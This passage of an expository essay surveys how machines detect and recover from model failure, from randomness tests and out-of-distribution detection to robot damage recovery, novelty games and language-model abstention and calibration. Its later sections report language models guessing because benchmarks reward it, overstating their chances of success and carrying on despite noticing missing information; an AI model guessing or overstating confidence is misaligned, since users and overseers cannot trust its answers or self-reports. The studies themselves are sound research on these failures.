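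This test is universal, meaning that n − C will reveal any pattern that a computable test of the fair coin detects, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. But no program can calculate C for every sequence. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing which shorter candidates will ever finish running, and no program can decide that in general (Turing's halting problem). A search for shorter programs will eventually find any pattern there is, but in general it can never establish that no pattern remains. Shen gives the example of a book of random digits that turns out to contain the digits of 8.5π, which hardly anyone would think to check for.

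The constant is a further problem when data are scarce. In an ordinary programming language, even a short instruction to print HHTT 25 times takes about 16 characters, or 128 bits, which is more than the 100 bits needed to list the tosses. The universal test is therefore of little use to a robot that must notice a failure after a few observations.

In practice, people use collections of simpler tests, such as the one Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2000) set out for cryptography in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*. It includes a runs test, which HHTT would pass, and a spectral test for repeating patterns, which should catch it if the sequence is long enough. Rukhin and colleagues warn that no set of statistical tests can guarantee that a generator is suitable for a particular use. This supports the critics' claim that nobody can prepare a program to recognise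 every failure, but it is not evidence that organisms do better. People would not recognise the digits of 8.5π by eye either, and evolution has had no way of computing C.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Sometimes a program has no long sequence to test, only a single picture, and must decide whether the picture belongs to any category it knows. An image classifier normally turns its scores for the categories into percentages that add up to 100. If it knows only dogs, cats and cars and is shown a toaster, it will still divide the 100 per cent among those three. This resembles the medical program with two diseases. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, write that researchers had known for decades that networks could give confident but meaningless answers to unfamiliar inputs.

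A network's confidence can even increase as inputs get further from its training data. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved this for a common type of network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2019). If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in one category approaches certainty. Suppose a simple network separates plums from melons by weight. It classifies a fruit slightly heavier than the dividing line as probably a melon, and its confidence grows with every extra gram, so it would label a piano a melon with more confidence than it would any real melon.

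A sensible remedy is to train a second model on the inputs themselves, so that it learns how probable each picture is and can reject improbable ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that it could fail badly. They trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and it rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The paper measured probability by the storage space each colour value would need, with less space meaning higher probability. The new animal and vehicle photographs needed about 3.5 bits per colour value, and the house numbers about 2.4. Other types of generative model made the same error.

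A biased coin shows how something can be very probable and still out of place. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because so many different sequences have about ten tails. A program that rejected only improbable sequences would accept 100 heads, although it should flag them. House numbers are a little like the 100 heads, since they are smoother and simpler than most photographs. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Joan Serrà and colleagues used this simplicity to detect house numbers far better, by comparing the model's rating of each picture with how small an ordinary compression program could make it. Their score is similar to Shen's universal test but can be used in practice.

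That may not be the whole explanation. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that errors in the trained models are a more plausible cause. A perfect model of animal and vehicle photographs should give house numbers almost no probability. If they are right, the model used to detect misspecification was also misspecified.

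In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues studied programs that learn to detect unfamiliar inputs by training only on familiar ones. They proved that no learning method can guarantee a detector nearly as good as the best one available to the program if nothing limits what the unfamiliar inputs may be.

One reason a program cannot always learn from its training data which inputs to reject is that different kinds of things can look the same. Suppose a fruit sorter learns from pictures of lemons, and some yellow plums look exactly like lemons. The sorter should accept anything that looks like a lemon in an orchard where such plums are rare, but reject the same pictures in an orchard where they are common. The training pictures are identical in both cases, so the program cannot learn from them which rule to follow.

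Fang, Li and colleagues showed that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the program's detectors have limited flexibility. They also proved that a program can learn to separate the two kinds of input in some cases, such as when they never overlap, there are only finitely many possible inputs, and the detectors are flexible enough. These theorems concern guarantees that must hold in every permitted case, so a detector can still work well in an ordinary orchard without such a guarantee. The theorems apply to any learner that meets their conditions, whether or not it is alive.

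### The monitor has a model too

A program that monitors for failure relies on assumptions that can also fail. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this problem arises in a self-driving car. Learned software turns camera and laser signals into a model of the road, and other software uses this model to choose what to do. Engineers can add a guard that rejects dangerous actions, but it checks each proposed action by simulating it in the same model. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving through the space where the pedestrian is standing.

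One option is to give the guard a separate, much simpler model. An emergency brake can use radar and the laws of motion without identifying what is ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong evidence that such a brake works within narrow limits, such as collisions straight ahead on a highway at less than 80 miles an hour. But it will sometimes brake when it should not. If the main system correctly identifies an empty cardboard box and decides to drive over it, the emergency brake may stop the car violently and cause a collision from behind. A third system could change lanes earlier to avoid any object it could not identify, but this would need a learned model too. If engineers add different brakes for highways and city streets, the car also needs a way to recognise which kind of road it is on.

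Adding another monitor does not end this regress, because no monitor is infallible. The practical aim is to use monitors that fail in different circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that varied systems are generally more reliable, but say it is hard to show how much the variety helps in a particular case.

The best reply to the regress is that a program can detect a failure from its results, without a theory of what went wrong. Gelman and Shalizi describe an extreme version, in which a program picks a model at random, keeps it until its total error becomes too large, and then picks another at random. Citing Ashby, they remark that this could work surprisingly well in some circumstances. Ashby's homeostat kept its essential variables within limits in much the same way.

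This still requires some assumptions. Somebody or something has to choose which results count and how much error is too much, and a broken clock can make a punctual robot appear late. But "the parcel arrived late" depends on far fewer assumptions than "snow has made the road slippery", so it remains useful in many more situations. Organisms avoid the regress in much the same way, by responding to general signs of trouble such as pain or breathlessness.

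The drawback is that results may come too late. Suppose a bank uses a program to approve 1,000 loans a month, and the economy changes in a way that makes the program's model useless. If the new borrowers start to default only after a year, the bank will have approved about 12,000 loans using the useless model before it sees the losses. It will also never find out which of the people it refused would have repaid. A program driving a car towards a missing bridge would get no clear result until the car fell.

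Prediction errors can give an earlier warning. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a design, based on a theory of human perception, in which the car's model continually predicts what the sensors will register. Small errors lead to small corrections, while a large error triggers a slower, more thorough process. The car could then detect, before it reached the gap, that the road surface ahead did not look as predicted. However, the design doesn't help if the model predicts the camera image correctly but misjudges the danger, for instance when the bridge looks sound but can no longer bear the car's weight.

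### Finding the fault and acting in the meantime

A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but not what. If a robot arrives late, its map, motor, clock or traffic forecast could be at fault. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter showed how a program could narrow the possibilities. It finds groups of parts that cannot all be working, then looks for the smallest sets of faulty parts that include at least one part from each group.

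Suppose a robot's wheel counter shows that it has moved 100 metres, while its satellite receiver and its camera both show 80. Either the counter is wrong, or the receiver and the camera are both wrong. If faults are rare and independent, the counter is more likely to be wrong, and the robot can test it on a measured stretch of floor.

This method can find faults only in the parts and assumptions on its list. Suppose the robot is standing on a ferry. The wheel counter registers no movement, the camera shows a motionless deck, and the satellite receiver indicates that the robot has travelled 80 metres. By the same reasoning, the robot should identify the receiver as the likely fault. But all three instruments are working, and the mistake is the assumption that the ground stays still. To find it, the robot would need a way to test an assumption that its designer never listed as something that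 could fail.

The robot still has to act while it looks for the fault. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) propose that a program should consult several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that it lacks knowledge. In their example, a program chooses between two boxes of marbles. One box has known payoffs that average zero. The other contains blue marbles, which might each pay −1, 0 or 1. A program that treats these three payoffs as equally probable is indifferent between the boxes. A cautious program values each box by its most pessimistic model, so it chooses the box with known payoffs. As it learns what blue marbles pay, its models come to agree and the extra caution disappears.

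A program can also respond to disagreement with a fixed fallback, such as stopping. Grau-Moya and colleagues prefer to let it learn the right response from experience, by training it with models that disagree in new situations. This is better than a fixed rule, since stopping is the wrong response for the driver on the railway crossing. But using several models helps only if they fail in different situations. A hundred models that all assume independent tosses, for example, will agree that the alternating coin is unpredictable.

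A monitor must also detect a failure while a fallback is still possible. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If its monitor takes two seconds to detect a failure, the car travels another 60 metres before it starts braking. A less accurate monitor may therefore be more useful if it reacts faster.

### Where new hypotheses come from

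A program can replace a failed model with one chosen at random, as in Gelman and Shalizi's extreme example, but this is hopeless when there are too many models to try. Statisticians more often expand the old model to include the missing feature, as Gelman's group did with income and voting. The old model is usually a special case of the new one, so they keep what it got right.

Some programs can add categories without anyone's help. In one standard statistical method, a program that has classified n animals gives the next one a probability of α / (n + α) of belonging to a new species, where α is a number chosen beforehand. If α is 1, the hundredth animal has a 1 per cent chance of being new. The number of species can grow without limit, but the program still describes every species by the same measurements. Wang (2025), in *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning*, reviews more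 ambitious systems that reject unknown inputs, group them into new categories and learn those categories alongside the old ones. Wang finds that most methods work well in practice but rely on rules of thumb, such as confidence thresholds, and lack guarantees about when they are safe.

Roli and colleagues would object that all these programs only recombine a vocabulary that somebody gave them. But a programming language with a few basic operations can express every computable pattern, including HHTT and the digits of 8.5π, so the difficulty is finding the right program among so many. DreamCoder, a system built by Kevin Ellis and colleagues (2021), addresses this by looking for pieces that its solutions to earlier problems have in common and turning them into new operations. Once it has learned an operation for finding the largest number in a list, for example, it can write a short program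 to sort the list. It could have expressed the same program in its original vocabulary, but the program would have been too long for it ever to find. Learning new operations therefore lets DreamCoder find more of the programs in its hypothesis class without enlarging the class itself.

Once a program has a new hypothesis, it must decide how probable to make it. Ordinary updating has no rule for this, since it only redistributes probability among hypotheses that are already there. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness* (2013). When a new possibility appears, the old ones should give up probability in proportion, so that for any two old possibilities A and B

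P(new)(A) / P(new)(B) = P(old)(A) / P(old)(B)

Suppose a robot attributes its late arrivals to traffic with probability 0.6 and to a weak battery with probability 0.4. It then learns that ferries exist and gives them a probability of 0.2 as the cause. Reverse Bayesianism changes the other two probabilities to 0.48 and 0.32, so traffic remains one and a half times as probable as the battery. The rule is called "reverse" because in ordinary Bayesian updating the remaining possibilities keep their relative probabilities when evidence rules others out, whereas here they keep them when new possibilities are added. The rule does not determine how much probability ferries should get or explain how the robot came to think of them.

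Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that even this modest rule is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, which had not occurred to him. He should now think an affair less probable relative to friendship, because a party would explain why two good friends would meet in secret. The new possibility changes how he should interpret his old evidence, so the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities should change.

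A natural repair is to return to the probabilities he had before he saw her at the house, add the possibility of the party being there, and then update again on everything he has seen. A program can do the same if it still has its old data, but the coin program may not have kept the order of the tosses. That order was irrelevant under its original model, so an efficient design would have stored only the totals, 50 heads and 50 tails. If somebody later suggests that the coin alternates, the program won't be able to check this until it has seen more tosses.

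## Experiments on machines that detect failure and recover

When a robot loses part of a leg, any model it has of its own body becomes wrong. Engineers have therefore used damage to test whether a machine can notice a failure and recover from it. How much such a test proves depends on who chose the damage, what signal revealed it, and what the machine could change in response.

### A robot that modelled its own body

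In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University reported on a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its program could simulate many bodies made of eight limbs joined in different ways, but the designers did not tell it which of them was its own. The process had five steps:

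1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The program searched for bodies that would have tilted in the same way, and produced 15 candidate models.
3. It simulated possible movements on all the candidates and picked the one on which their predictions disagreed most.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program used the new readings to improve the candidates. It repeated steps 2 to 4 until the robot had made 16 movements.
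5. The program took the most accurate model, searched in simulation for a way of moving forward, and had the robot carry it out.

The third step makes the search efficient. Suppose one candidate has a short left leg and another has a short right leg. If the robot raises both legs, both candidates predict the same tilt, so the movement can't help choose between them. If it pushes down with the left leg alone, one candidate may predict a tilt of two degrees and the other a tilt of ten, and the reading will count against at least one of them.

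In 30 runs, this method found the correct arrangement of limbs 13 times. Two versions that used random movements and about the same amount of computing found it seven and eight times. The program could not compare its models with the real body, but models that agreed more at the end of a run tended to be more accurate. Grau-Moya and colleagues use disagreement among models to make a program cautious, whereas this robot used it to choose its next experiment.

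The experimenters then removed the lower part of one leg. The program was designed to restart its modelling when it received unexpected sensor readings. After 16 more movements, it estimated the length of the damaged leg, which was 9.7 centimetres, with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. The versions with random movements were wrong by 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres. Using the revised model, the program found a different gait, and the robot moved forward again. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson counted test movements but gave no recovery time. They also allowed for an outside signal to restart the modelling, so their experiment is better evidence of diagnosis than of unaided detection.

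The robot had no list of injuries, but its designers had limited the kinds of injury it could represent. After the damage, the program could change the lengths of the limbs in its model of the body, but not how they were joined. It could therefore represent a broken leg as a short one, but could not represent a slippery floor or a stuck motor. If one of these had caused the trouble, the program could only have looked for the combination of leg lengths that came closest to explaining it.

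### Searching for a gait that still works

A robot can also recover without finding out what is wrong. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a large stock of gaits to try after damage. Each gait was a set of 36 numbers that controlled 18 motors. Searching through all possible gaits on a damaged robot would take far too long, so they did most of the work before the damage.

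A program simulated the intact robot and sorted its gaits by how much of the time each of the six legs touched the ground. For each combination of these six proportions, it kept the fastest gait it found. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the program had produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with the predicted speed of each. Some gaits hardly used the left middle leg, for example, and others hardly used the right front one.

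After an injury, the robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed with a camera that senses depth, and revises the map. In simplified form, after one trial

new prediction for gait x = old prediction for x + s × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

where s is the similarity between gait x and the tested gait, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that relies on the left middle leg, but the robot manages only 0.05. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a predicted speed of 0.28 then falls to 0.08, so one trial makes a whole family of gaits unattractive. A gait with a similarity of 0.1 hardly changes. The robot picks the next gait by its predicted speed and by how uncertain that prediction still is, and stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best speed predicted for any gait.

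Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in four ways, and in a fifth condition made a temporary repair to one leg. They ran 40 trials of the method in each condition and compared the results with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. These are the median speeds in metres per second:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
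| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of a leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover in the four damaged conditions. After the makeshift repair it took 29 seconds. A robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin, used the same method to cope with 14 kinds of fault, usually in under 30 seconds. These faults included a joint stuck at 45 degrees and a joint with a permanent 45-degree offset.

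This is good evidence against the claim that machines can withstand only the disturbances their designers specified. The experimenters chose the injuries but did not include them in the simulations used to build the map, and the robot did not need to identify them. Like Ashby's homeostat, the robot responded to a bad result whatever the cause, but it also used its map to learn from each failure. When Cully and colleagues removed the map and had a standard learning method search the 36 numbers directly, the method found no working gait.

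The map also limited the recovery, because the robot could choose only among the gaits in it. The robot could not drag itself on its belly, for example, unless the simulation had already found a similar movement. The designers measured success by speed, so a gait that took the robot quickly towards a staircase would have scored well. The recovery also depended on a working depth camera. If damage had made the camera register a high speed while the robot was standing still, the search would have stopped at the first gait it tried.

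### Newer self-models and controllers

Engineers now often build a robot's self-model from camera images. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes such a model as a general representation of a robot's shape and structure that the robot can acquire at any time without human help. The robot can then update the model as its body changes, but the camera adds a new source of failure, because a program that doesn't clean up its images could mistake a dirty lens for a change in the robot's body. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, noise and cluttered backgrounds impaired existing systems, including their recovery from damage. They restored nearly normal performance by cleaning the images and separating the robot from its background.

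Soft robots need frequent updates even without accidents, because their flexible parts wear out quickly and no two are quite alike. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) studied a soft wrist held up by six plastic cylinders with lattice walls. A camera inside the wrist records how far it has bent, and a program uses this to estimate the force on it. Cutting a strut makes the wrist bend further under the same force, so the estimate becomes wrong.

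Avtges and colleagues listed 54 places where a cylinder could be cut or melted, and trained a neural network on examples of both. From this network they derived 30 force estimates, each of which assumes a different state of damage. After new damage, the program combines them as

F = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + a₃₀F₃₀

and chooses the weights a₁ to a₃₀ that best match a set of known forces. For example, if the true force is 10 newtons and two of the estimates are 12 and 8, giving each a weight of one half produces the right answer. With several thousand readings, the program can find weights that work over many positions and forces. No single estimate has to describe the actual damage, so the method can handle combinations that were not in the training.

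The wrist needed 60 seconds of readings and 4.5 seconds of computing to adapt. In one test, a robot arm used the wrist to feel its way along a curved surface, and kept contact for 85 per cent of the path. The experimenters then burned one cylinder and cut another. Without adaptation, the arm lost contact with the surface and failed before the end of the path. After adaptation, it again kept contact for an average of 85 per cent of the path over three attempts. The program also adapted to cylinders that people had cut and glued back together, although its training included no repairs. The glue left the cylinders a little stiffer or softer than before, so the program could adapt to a repair in the same way as to other changes.

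This recovery is fast, but it relies on outside help that the 2006 robot did not need. To find the weights, the program needs either readings from a separate force sensor or an object of known weight to pick up. The published procedure also has no step for detecting damage, so a person or another system must start the recovery. The program can change only the 30 weights, so it can estimate only forces that some mixture of the original estimates can match.

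In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one controller to move many different bodies. They generated random two-legged and four-legged robots in simulation, some with wheels, and varied their weights, motors and joint limits widely. The controller received no description of the body it was moving and had to infer it from what happened after each command, using a memory of up to about 18 seconds. This memory carried over between attempts, so the controller could use what happened in a fall to do better on the next attempt.

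In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested the controller on ten commercial and research robots it had not been trained on. They scored progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. The controller averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of controllers trained specially for each robot. A version that received a description of the body but had a much shorter memory averaged 0.78. This suggests that recent experience was more useful than the description.

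The same controller also ran on real robots. When the experimenters locked a robot's knee, it went on walking on its other three legs. When they locked the wheels of another, it changed from rolling to stepping, and it also adapted to added weight and to stilts. The controller's stored connections stayed the same throughout, and only the contents of its memory changed. The calculation that moved the legs also adjusted for the fault, so the controller had no separate alarm or diagnosis.

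Liu and colleagues point out that the training did not include a locked knee. It did include robots with widely varying joint limits, and a locked knee is an extreme joint limit. Similarly, a robot on stilts resembles a robot with long legs. The controller is therefore robust well beyond the particular bodies it trained on, but it is less clear how robust it is to kinds of variation that were not in its training. It also has only one task, following commands to move, so if a robot's battery caught fire, the controller would keep it walking if it could.

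### Games whose rules change without warning

When a robot is damaged, noticing the problem is hard to separate from solving it. SAIL-ON, a research programme that the American defence research agency DARPA began in 2019, tried to measure the two separately. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) explain in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* that the programme distinguished detecting a novelty, characterising it and adapting to it.

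Some teams in SAIL-ON invented changes to games and other simulated worlds, and other teams built programs that had to cope with these changes. In a typical trial, a program played a series of games under the usual rules until the organisers changed something without announcing it. The program had to report when the world had changed, and it received separate scores for this report and for how well it played after the change. In some trials the organisers told the program about the change, which let them measure adaptation separately from detection.

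The separation matters because a good score on one measure can hide a failure on the other. Suppose a new rule in Monopoly doubles the rent on streets that a program never visits. The program will keep winning without detecting the change. If the bank stops paying out money, another program may report the change at once and still go bankrupt because it has no better strategy.

Wiktor Piotrowski, Roni Stern and colleagues built one of the programs that did both, described in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (2023). Its task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program used a physics model to predict the pole's motion, and treated a large difference between prediction and observation as a sign of novelty. It then searched for small changes to the numbers in its model, such as the strength of gravity or the pole's length, until the model matched the observations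 again. This worked quickly for novelties that changed those numbers. But a model with no term for wind could only imitate wind by adjusting something else, much as Bongard's robot could only adjust the lengths of its legs.

Kejriwal and colleagues, funded by SAIL-ON, tested how players that cannot adapt at all perform when a game's payoffs change. They took 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Normally each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers changed these payoffs in 20 ways and measured each strategy's performance relative to its opponents, with 0.5 meaning an even result.

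Multiplying every payoff by 100 made no difference. Other changes were very disruptive, especially those that reversed the order of the payoffs. Players that always cooperated or always defected scored from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the rules. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, scored about the same throughout, and Kejriwal and colleagues count it among the most robust strategies.

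But over a whole match, tit-for-tat's opponent can exploit it at most once more than it exploits the opponent, so the two finish almost level whatever the payoffs are. Its steadiness therefore has little to do with coping. One of the new rules gives each player 10,000 points if both defect and 6,000 if both cooperate. Two tit-for-tat players would keep cooperating and earn 40 per cent less than they could by defecting, yet their scores would still be even. A score relative to equally inflexible opponents can't show this kind of loss.

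The poker results have a similar explanation. Kejriwal and colleagues tested ten simple strategies under five new rules, such as making players swap hands before the cards were shown. The strategy that chose its actions at random had the highest average robustness, because a new ranking of hands cannot disrupt the play of a strategy that ignores its cards. None of the strategies could detect or adapt to a change, so the study shows how fixed strategies perform under new rules, but not how well a learning program would do.

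Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, propose harder tests for programs that can learn. In one example, the rook in a chess game suddenly moves like a bishop. In another, a program trained on chess and its variants has to play poker or backgammon after seeing five to ten demonstration games. The program would have no model of the new rules, so it could not search ahead through possible moves. Samothrakis and colleagues report no results, but ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover, tests a related ability. Somebody has to invent the new rules in all such tests, so they can show that a program copes with surprises its own designers did not foresee, but not with surprises nobody could foresee.

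### A classifier led to false certainty

All the machines above that recovered had some signal from the world, such as a tilt, a speed or a known force. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, show how badly a program can fail when its only signal is its own confidence. They asked whether a program trained on samples from Earth could recognise life elsewhere, where the chemistry might be unfamiliar. They tested this in the artificial world Avida, whose creatures are small computer programs that copy themselves.

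An Avida program is a string of instructions, each written as a letter from a to z. There are about 5.4 trillion strings of nine letters, and an earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them can reproduce. Gupta and Adami therefore knew the right answer for every nine-letter string, which nobody knows for real chemistry. They trained a neural network on most of the replicators and an equal number of random strings that do not replicate. On 7,236 new strings, half of each kind, it made two mistakes, an accuracy of 99.97 per cent.

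They then searched for strings that the network would wrongly classify as replicators. A program started with a random string or one letter repeated nine times, changed one letter at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence that the string was a replicator. In all 1,560 runs, this confidence reached practically 100 per cent within 300 steps, but none of the resulting strings could reproduce. Most differed from the nearest true replicator in three or four of their nine letters.

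The two mistakes in the ordinary test amount to about one error in every 1,800 strings that do not replicate. If that rate held for all 5.4 trillion strings, which is a rough guess from only two errors, the network would wrongly accept about three billion of them, or some 80,000 for each true replicator. This problem was hard to see in the test because half of the test strings were replicators, whereas only about one string in 150 million is a replicator in the whole space.

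How often the network failed depended on the search. When the letters changed at random, its best confidence averaged 19 to 29 per cent, so the network fails this reliably only when the search looks for strings that exploit it. Under the original search, several other classifiers failed just as completely, but a random forest resisted better. Its average confidence reached 41 per cent when the search started from repeated letters and 75 per cent when it started from random strings, and between 13 and 26 per cent of those searches ended at a true replicator.

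Here the search program supplied the disturbance, and the network received no signal that anything was wrong. It could not change in response or flag a string as unfamiliar. Running each string in Avida would have exposed any error by showing whether the string copied itself. That check may be impossible on another planet, so Gupta and Adami worry about false discoveries. They acknowledge that instruments on space missions produce chemical measurements, not strings of letters, so their experiment only suggests a weakness in methods that use those measurements.

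### Questions that have no answer

Language models can at least decline to answer, so researchers can test whether they decline when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko, Mark Ibrahim, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Samuel Bell, is the largest such test. It draws on 20 sets of questions, including questions whose answers nobody knows, questions that rest on false assumptions and questions that leave out necessary information. A typical question of the last kind might ask how much change a customer receives without mentioning what the customer bought. The question writers supply the disturbance, and the model can detect it only from the wording of the question and what it has learned.

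Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining from answering than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models abstain 24 per cent less often on average when they should have, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that the training was meant to improve. Carefully written instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

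A model may detect that information is missing and still fail to respond appropriately. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Chenrui Fan, Ming Li, Lichao Sun and Tianyi Zhou removed a necessary fact from mathematical problems. Reasoning models wrote much longer answers to these than to complete problems. Many flagged early on that something seemed to be missing, but kept trying to solve them. SAIL-ON was designed to measure this distinction between detection and response.

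Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, offer an explanation for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that errors first arise because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then after its first stage of training, a model should get at least about a fifth of such birthdays wrong.

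Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point, so training for high scores on these tests rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is

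p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary marking it would gain 0.6 points.

OpenAI's own figures show that accuracy, the usual score, hides how often a model answers wrongly. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes. The comparison also shows that developers can make a model abstain far more often, so the failures in *AbstentionBench* are not a fixed limit of language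 models.

### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

A better marking scheme helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its first stage of training but less so after the training that turned it into an assistant. A model can therefore contain the information needed for good estimates without using it in its answers.

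Longer tasks are harder to judge than single questions, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. When the researchers gave the models a record of their earlier failures, some lowered their estimates of success and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others did not.

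In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Jean Kaddour and colleagues also found that some systems that succeeded on 22 per cent of their tasks predicted success on 77 per cent. Estimates made when reviewing the finished work were not reliably better than those made before starting, even though the review had more information. The estimates were best calibrated when the instructions asked the model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct, which suggests that models need to be told to look for faults in a plausible solution.

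### Correcting errors without outside help

A model can in principle correct itself without new information, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that had answered 83 and 87 could therefore detect its mistake by multiplying them.

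Early language models seldom detected their own failures and recovered from them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and improve their own answers. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89 per cent after two. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, an outside signal that a model would not have in practice.

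Training can improve a language model's ability to correct its own errors. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for improving its first answer on a second attempt. Before this training, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by about 11 percentage points between the first attempt and the second. After it, accuracy rose from 60 to 64.4 per cent between attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded for correct final answers had begun to go back over its own steps and revise them, although nobody had shown it how. These models needed outside feedback during training, but could correct some errors without it afterwards.

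In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui tested why models without such training fail. He placed the same error either in the user's question or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models often corrected the error in the question but carried on from it in their own answer, a blind spot that Tsui measured at 64.5 per cent on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models could evidently recognise these errors, but continuing a text did not ordinarily prompt them to check for any.

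Such prompting cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. If the model has somebody's birthday wrong, it may reconsider the date ten times and find no inconsistency. To correct the error it needs an outside source, such as a search engine, as Bongard's robot needed its tilt sensors. A model that writes software can get a similar signal by running the program and reading the error messages. This catches many mistakes that rereading would miss, but a program that passes all its tests may still fail on 29 February if none of them includes that date.

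## How far today's AI systems show common sense

Tests of common sense can miss failures, but good results can still count against predictions that machines would do badly. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, claimed that there was no adequate material for training a program to converse. This claim looks wrong, because language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they sometimes make mistakes that few people would.

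Dreyfus's prediction has held up better. He expected that attempts to write common sense down as facts would fail, and the systems that now come closest to it were trained on text and pictures instead. Learning also let them avoid the frame problem in its original form.

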